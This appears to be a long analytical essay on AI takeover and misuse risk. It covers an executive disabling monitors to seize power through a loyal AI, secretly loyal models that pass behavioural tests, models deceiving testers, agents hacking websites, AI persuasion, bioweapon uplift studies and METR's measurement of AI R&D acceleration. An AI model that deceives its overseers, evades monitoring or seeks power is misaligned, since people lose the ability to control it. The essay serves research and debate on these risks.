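The chief executive succeeds only because alignment worked. Kastner admits it is hard to see how developers could give AIs the right goals without being able to tell what goals they have. Safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about alignment, and Kastner thinks the assumption that it works may well be false. In that case, the chief executive would have switched off the monitors for an AI that could give its successors its own aims instead of his, and a failed attempt at human takeover could easily become an AI takeover.

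Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent if no AI takeover happens, and higher if small groups count too. If an AI takeover had a 50 percent chance of happening, the overall range would be 1 to 10 percent. These are guesses. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Kastner's story thought success less likely, guessing with low confidence that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI would multiply the odds of such a dictatorship by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. But this objection applies to speeches and social media, and is weaker if the executive has an army of loyal robots.

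Davidson calls the risk of AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover first but also lists extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. It knows of only a few dozen people working to prevent such concentration. It also suggests that fear of misaligned AI might deter people from attempting a coup, because the AI could turn on them.

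In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas companies try to reward AIs for being kind and honest. A person willing to seize the world might well be vengeful or sadistic, and an AI seems less likely to be. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous blunders than a human ruler would.

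He acknowledges that if an AI seized power, its training would have gone wrong, but he hopes the training might still have given it mostly decent values even though it failed to make the AI accept human control. He also notes that future models may train mostly on automated tasks, and might care more about tidy code and efficient use of resources than about anything people value. AI agents' behaviour has also become less reassuring since he wrote. Pistillo and colleagues cite cases of misaligned agents trying to hack government websites and other companies.

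Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay raised a stronger objection, that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction. Most of what people want involves other people, so even a tyrant would probably keep some alive, and their descendants might one day recover. One opponent replied that a ruler might replace people with more agreeable AIs if that were possible. That could happen, but only under an unusual tyrant, whereas an AI with no interest in people would have reason to kill everyone if it had a use for the space they occupy.

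One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raised an awkward consequence of this comparison, which is that a human takeover could be an improvement if it prevented an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. A human takeover that ended the risk of an AI takeover would then be an improvement whenever that risk was above 10 percent. Another participant replied that coups succeed mainly in worlds where AIs follow orders, and an AI takeover is unlikely in those worlds anyway, so a successful coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. This reply seems right, but only if the AI really hands power to the person who gave the orders.

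### Telling the two paths apart

Kastner notes that the chief executive's rise looks basically the same from the outside whether Agent-5 serves him or is only using him. The clearest difference is how the loyalty began. In Kastner's story, a person gives an order, collects permissions and has monitors switched off. An AI that acquired its own goals in ordinary training would leave no such trail. But signs of tampering would not prove that a human was responsible. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists human insiders and misaligned AIs as possible attackers with the same direct access to training systems and data. Investigators would need to know who authorised the change and whether an AI had persuaded that person to do so.

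Auditors could also check whether a model treats one person differently from comparable people. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a publicly deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Their definition of a secret loyalty requires that someone caused it on purpose, so favouritism alone is not proof. They also report that researchers can already build secretly loyal models that pass behavioural tests, so auditors may have to examine a model's training and internal workings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, so that researchers can compare methods of detecting them.

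The most direct test of whether a ruler controls his AI would be whether it still obeys him when obeying would mean losing power, for instance when he orders it to accept a replacement. Even this test can mislead while he is still useful to the AI. A misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place for years because other governments would rather negotiate with a person.

Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government could stop insiders from tampering with AIs to gain their loyalty, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Companies would have to monitor all their staff, including the chief executive, with a system that nobody could switch off and no single person or AI fully understood. Much of this would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to tamper with its successor. But 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it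 easier for officials to seize power themselves.

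## The case that misuse by people remains the larger danger

Terrorists, criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, as might insiders who try to seize power. Several critics of the takeover scenarios expect all these people to remain more dangerous than the systems they use. Some doubt that AI will gain much power unless institutions hand it over, which institutions do slowly. Others point to a period when AI can help attackers but has no plans of its own, or object that the scenarios account for improvements in attackers' technology but not in defenders'.

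### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and see it as a tool that people can keep under control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and the benefits took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real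 hospitals. Self-driving cars needed two decades of practice and improvement, while the game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar cycle in a few hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does good or harm mainly when people put it to use. If they are right, automating AI research matters much less than it does in the scenarios, because even an enormous acceleration of research inside one company would not by itself change much outside it. They also doubt that such an acceleration will come suddenly.

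In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people lose control of AI in two steps, as it first becomes more capable and then acquires power. Alignment researchers mostly take the second step for granted and try to make sure a powerful AI behaves well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent that step. An organisation can limit an AI to the permissions its task requires, audit it before use, monitor it afterwards and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt a falling stock market. They expect companies to do much of this out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

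Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a chance of about 2 percent of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further observations settled the question. Nobody can settle the risk of nuclear war that way, because it depends on how events unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor know that leading models have already deceived their testers, but they treat deception as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage of being able to look inside the model.

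They take misuse more seriously, but they do not expect AI companies to prevent it. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the user does next. Training models to refuse therefore cannot be the main defence. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff have to provide most of the protection against fraud, and checks on the purchase of materials have to provide most of it against biological weapons. Many of these defences would also hinder a misaligned AI.

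If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most important harms to come from people and organisations that use it to pursue their ordinary interests, rather than from terrorists. They mention inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an answer to the takeover scenarios, where the armed forces often give AI its power.

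### Fast adopters and strong adversaries

The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cites a study that found the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

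*AI 2027* requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI early. Little stops an AI company from using its own latest model, and Pistillo and colleagues found thousands of research agents at Anthropic, which supports this point.

The AI Futures Project agrees that audits, monitoring and limited permissions are useful while AI is close to human level. In its own hopeful ending, a mediocre control system keeps people alive long enough to find something better. But it expects such measures to fail against a superintelligence, which it compares to a national intelligence service that can get around a password good enough to stop most ordinary criminals. Organisations that face an intelligence service also have to make sure that their own staff are loyal, which for an AI means making sure that it is aligned.

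The group also rejects the idea of a separate class of speculative risks. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and the middle half of the estimates on the prediction site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. In early March 2020, predictions of a global COVID pandemic also rested on unproven assumptions. Uncertainty about whether a danger is real is a poor reason to ignore it. This seems right, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask governments to do nothing. They want measures that would help whether or not the danger is real, and the two groups agree on several, including transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

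Researchers still disagree about how readily people would give power to an AI that had become very capable inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted tests of this kind in advance, because people often give to charity anyway. Even so, the result makes it harder to rule out that an AI could persuade people to give it power.

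### Attackers do not wait for adoption

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the slow-adoption argument about jobs but not about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their optimism about misuse rests on the balance between offence and defence. They say it never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker has no organisation to retrain and no regulator to satisfy.

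The clarification exposes a weakness in their view. If attackers adopt AI quickly, slow adoption by institutions makes misuse worse, because the schools, hospitals and power grids that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as badly defended need the new defences. They answer with the history of computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet and teenagers could bring down leading websites, society responded with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. Later, anyone could download programs that found software flaws far faster than any human, and these came to be used mainly for defence.

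They call this approach resilience and contrast it with keeping dangerous models out of people's hands, which they think can delay the danger by only a few months. For biology, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps. But resilience requires many agencies and companies to act together, and they concede that the American government has been bad at organising this. That record is discouraging because the danger might arrive within a year or two.

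### The interval before the crossover

*AI 2027* describes no AI-assisted terrorist attack, although even the first model in its scenario could help with one. People concerned with biosecurity can fairly object that the scenario moves too quickly through the dangerous period between when AI can first help someone make a biological weapon and when misalignment becomes the main danger.

*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast from the months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, separates help with known weapons from help with research on new ones, and help for experts from help for novices. Someone replying below the forecast matched several of these thresholds to the models in *AI 2027*.

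| What the AI can do | Median date in the forecast | Comparable model in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts obtain and use known biological weapons | Already reached in 2025 | Agent-1, late 2025 |
| Help novices do the same | Late 2025 | No direct match |
| Help experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | Agent-2, January 2027 |
| Help novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | Probably Agent-3, March 2027 |

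On this reading, attackers in *AI 2027* have useful AI for nearly two years before Agent-4 starts plotting in September 2027. The last six months are the most dangerous, because Agent-3 could perhaps guide novices in creating a new pathogen.

Terrorists could get a model as good as Agent-3 before the crossover, although open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones and even a reckless company might hesitate to publish the weights of something so dangerous. If open models were six months behind, one that good would appear in September 2027, the month of the crossover. A shorter lag or a theft would make one available before then.

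The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how various AI abilities would change that chance.

| Assumption about AI | Experts' median | Top forecasters' median |
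|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Matches a top team of experts at solving problems in virology laboratories | 1.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Helps a tenth of non-experts synthesise a virus, and passes two other tests | 2.3 percent | 3 percent |

*AI and Biological Risk* concludes that AI had probably met the second assumption by 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on a test of virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. The forecast also warns that scores on the test do not translate directly into ability in a laboratory.

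If the annual risk is 1.5 percent, the chance of such an epidemic within three years is a little over 4 percent. Scenarios tend to leave out shocks this unlikely. But an attack that killed 100,000 people could change the rest of the scenario without coming close to ending civilisation. Governments might take control of the AI companies before the crossover, or blame one another and go to war.

### How much AI helps beginners

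These estimates depend on how much AI helps, which researchers have begun to measure. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when a beginner used them, so the participants were not getting the best out of them. About 90 percent reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

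In the laboratory, AI helped much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and the participants received training only in safety rules and how to use AI.

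Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and more completions on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. From the pooled data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62). A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but too few people succeeded to distinguish a small benefit from none. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

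One interpretation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, read the participants' conversations with the AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 56 people apparently chose the right materials and 12 succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and counting only those people raises the rate to as much as 41 percent.

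According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. However, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, identifies three technical barriers that make it very unlikely, for now, that a lone attacker could engineer a virus and start an epidemic. GovAI limits that conclusion to this route and says that anthrax and state programmes need separate study.

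Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will reach a dangerous level with AI first and matter more. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biology research with its Claude chatbot, and the users were scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). A trial with experts would be much harder to design. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the people who helped run the beginners' trial calls for pilot studies and says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

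Companies' own tests are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon by a factor of 2.53, below its danger threshold of 5. But *AI and Biological Risk* points out that the group without AI scored 25 percent, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125 percent.

### Defences that improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* assumes that new technology will help attackers but not defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), he notes that even in the race ending, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet engineered diseases kill almost everyone a year later, as though nobody had improved the defences against infection.

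He lists defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light can clean indoor air, sensors could detect unknown viruses, and new treatments could strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air would reduce the spread of a disease fourfold, early warning to infected people threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring that number down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would die out.

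Buterin thinks the defences might deter an AI from attacking even if they would not save everyone, because an AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose from a high chance of even partial failure. He admits that his argument does not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either would give the AI a sudden and complete victory.

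His argument depends on local authorities that the AI does not control running the defences, on the AI being unable to hack all of them at once, and on it not having persuaded people that they need no protection. He is more optimistic than most security experts about preventing hacking, and expects software developers to eventually have AI that can find every important flaw in a program before its release. To guard against persuasion, he suggests that people use a second AI, loyal to them, to check what the first one tells them.

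The AI Futures Project argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that there is no defence if the defender's AI is as misaligned as the attacker's, and this applies to Buterin too. He expects the world's second-strongest AI to fit buildings with sensors and filters, but in the race ending that AI is Chinese and makes a deal with the American one. The group concedes that defence might work if some AIs were aligned, as when Elara-3 bargains for humanity in Veld's scenario. Buterin's plan therefore still depends on somebody solving alignment, and he supports that work. He also wants AI development to slow down, because he thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three.

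The same defences should work better against people. A terrorist group with a stolen model could not easily hack every sensor in a country or persuade its inhabitants to switch off their filters. Buterin's argument makes the bioweapon ending less plausible, but it strengthens the case for spending on protection against human attackers. He worries about such attackers anyway, and considers people close to the military the primary source of risk.

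The difficulty is that fitting filters and lamps into the world's buildings is the kind of change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Buterin replies that an economy able to cover the prairies with factories by 2030 could also install them. His reply holds for the end of the scenario, but before the crossover, AI can already help attackers and there is no robot economy to install the equipment.

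He also wants many people to have strong AI, because he thinks defence becomes hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead. He would rather "armor the sheep" than rely on a dominant power to hunt the wolves. Open-weight models help with this but also give attackers better tools, so the defences have to be in place first.

### Who can get the strongest models

Events in 2026 partly support the scenarios' assumption that the strongest models stay inside the companies that built them.

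In April, Anthropic withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. On 9 June, after about two months of restricted access, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*), relying instead on safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

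Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because they estimate that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A head start that short helps if defenders can use it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and that Anthropic had disclosed 4,866 more to the software's maintainers.

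Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. They do this through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

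Distillation requires access to a model's answers, which outsiders normally get only after a company releases the model. An automated researcher kept in-house would be much harder to copy without a spy or a break-in. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The assumption of secrecy therefore looks reasonable for the newest systems but poor for those several months old. Copies of the older systems could still be dangerous if they are already good enough for an attack.

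Hackers have carried out attacks without the newest AI systems. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026).

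These warnings are good evidence that misuse is frequent and growing. They also support Kapoor and Narayanan's claims that attackers adopt AI quickly and that ordinary defences still work. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

The number of cyberattacks is a poor guide to the chance of an epidemic, because a hospital can usually restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. A few years without a biological attack would not settle how large the risk is either. Two years would pass without a large human-caused epidemic about 95 percent of the time if the annual risk were 2.3 percent, and more than 99 percent of the time if it were 0.3 percent.

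## Would automated research speed up AI progress as much as the scenarios assume?

Attackers in *AI 2027* have little time to use dangerous models before misalignment becomes the main danger, because automated research lets the company reach each milestone soon after the last. If research sped up less, people might live for years with systems that can help a terrorist but cannot outwit their developers. Attackers would then have more time to cause a catastrophe, and alignment researchers would have more time to learn from their failures.

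The most detailed measurements of the speed-up are in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for eleven weeks. The findings led several forecasters to expect much faster progress, though others think those forecasters read too much into them.

### Dividing human years by a multiplier

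To calculate how long each step of the takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence) would take, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed stock of computers. They then divide that time by the research progress multiplier.

*AI 2027* estimates that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take humans alone 3.4 years, according to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast. The superhuman coder multiplies research speed by 5, which would shorten the step to about eight months. The superhuman AI researcher's multiplier of 25 would shorten it to seven weeks. The multiplier rises during the step, so the time needed is between these two figures. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, the time is H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a), where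 H is the human time and a and b are the multipliers at the start and end. This gives about four months. The scenario allows five months, from March to August 2027.

The estimates of how long humans would need for each step involve guesswork. To get 3.4 years, the two forecasters reasoned that whatever produced a superhuman coder might also produce a superhuman researcher with a little more work, and that otherwise human engineers would need roughly 2 to 15 years. The estimates for later steps are far less certain. The forecasters suppose that people would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, with an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million. At a multiplier of 2,000, 95 years of work would take two and a half weeks and a million years would take five centuries.

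The multiplier also applies only to algorithms. Suppose a normal year brings one unit of AI progress, half from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI makes algorithms improve ten times faster while the company keeps adding chips at its usual rate, the year brings 5 units from algorithms and 0.5 from chips, so overall progress is 5.5 times normal. Aschenbrenner's tenfold estimate shrinks in the same way. Conversely, if overall progress has doubled and computing power is growing as before, algorithms must be improving three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

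### Experiments, judgment and harder ideas

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and the other tenth took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster. For research to be 250 times faster, no more than 0.4 percent of the original working time could stay at the old pace.

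Experiments are the part of AI research most likely to stay slow, because testing a new training method means training models, and a company has a limited number of chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. With computing power fixed, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as much labour makes algorithms improve ten times faster.

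AI could ease this limit by choosing better experiments, so the company learns more from each one. That takes research taste, which is probably harder to train than coding. A computer can check millions of coding exercises automatically, but learning whether a research direction was good may take months and a great deal of computing power. *AI 2027* assumes that automated coders solve this problem within months by building suitable training exercises.

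Even researchers with good taste find the easy ideas first. An AI that speeds up research also uses up those ideas faster, and each further gain takes more effort than the last.

The AI Futures Project built all three limits into its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025. To estimate when AI will automate coding, the model extends METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, adjusting for slower growth in chips and for help from AI itself. The time from then to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how much automated coding helps, how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly that taste improves.

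After that, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before, even with no additional chips. If it doesn't, the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more computing power. Further gains in coding hardly matter by this stage, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run.

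The group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model also made a fast takeoff look less certain. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year. He raised this to 30 percent on his own judgment, partly because a company with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. *AI 2027* covers a similar distance in nine months, so by late 2025 Lifland, one of its authors, thought a takeoff that fast was possible but unlikely. The group warns that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

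### METR at Anthropic

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

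In the main measurement, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and they include models that Anthropic has not released.

The result depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR settles on "around twice", but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the estimate applies to the messier work that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, has in mind.

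The cause of the steeper curve is also uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current extra speed, perhaps about 80 percent, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it. The public has reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's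 scores are rising faster, but has to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates rest on Anthropic's data.

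Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it only plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

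### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

To compare Anthropic with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the speed-up AI had caused. METR attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure. The same calculation gives 1.3 if one starts from the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers, and 2.6 if progress is three times as fast.

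The factor of 1.7 covers all AI progress, while the larger multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms. If chips supply half of progress and their contribution grows at its usual rate, a factor of 1.7 overall means algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as usual.

The effect on researchers has to be larger still. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that it would take perhaps ten times as much labour by now, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth considerably more than a team of ten.

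Lifland and colleagues compared the factor of 1.7 with the scenario, in which AI provides the same boost in about April 2027, a month after OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. They concluded that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

A rough check with the multipliers in the story gives a smaller lead. OpenBrain's multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5), and its multiplier of 3 in January 2027 makes it twice as fast. Overall progress in the story therefore becomes 1.7 times as fast by January 2027 at the latest, no more than about three months after METR finished its study. However, those multipliers compare research with and without AI at a single moment, whereas METR compares the present pace with the past. If ideas have become harder to find since then, matching METR's figure takes a larger multiplier, and the lead grows.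 Anthropic seems to be roughly on the scenario's schedule or ahead of it on this measure, but the five-month lead is less certain.

The speed-up surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All the members now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

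| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
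| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that requirement rules out some of the fastest growth. Most of the other methods leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, which could make their dates too late.

The methods agree fairly well, but they draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures about itself, or both, so one mistake could shift most of the dates together. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly, and the group has not worked out why. The group published the update in a hurry and says it may contain errors, though it doubts they would change the main conclusions.

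### Other explanations for the same curve

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that people should prepare for 2027, but worries that some now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date substantially.

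METR's result changed Mowshowitz's view less than other people's because he had already expected something like it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic may instead have benefited late from an advance that OpenAI had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale trial and error to think before they answer. The scores of Anthropic's models did not show a similar change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong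 evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress could continue at its new rate without accelerating further. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace up since then, and Anthropic has removed METR's reasons for crediting AI.

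The graph alone is not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) also fits the same scores quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. With so few models, one unusually good release can change the estimate considerably.

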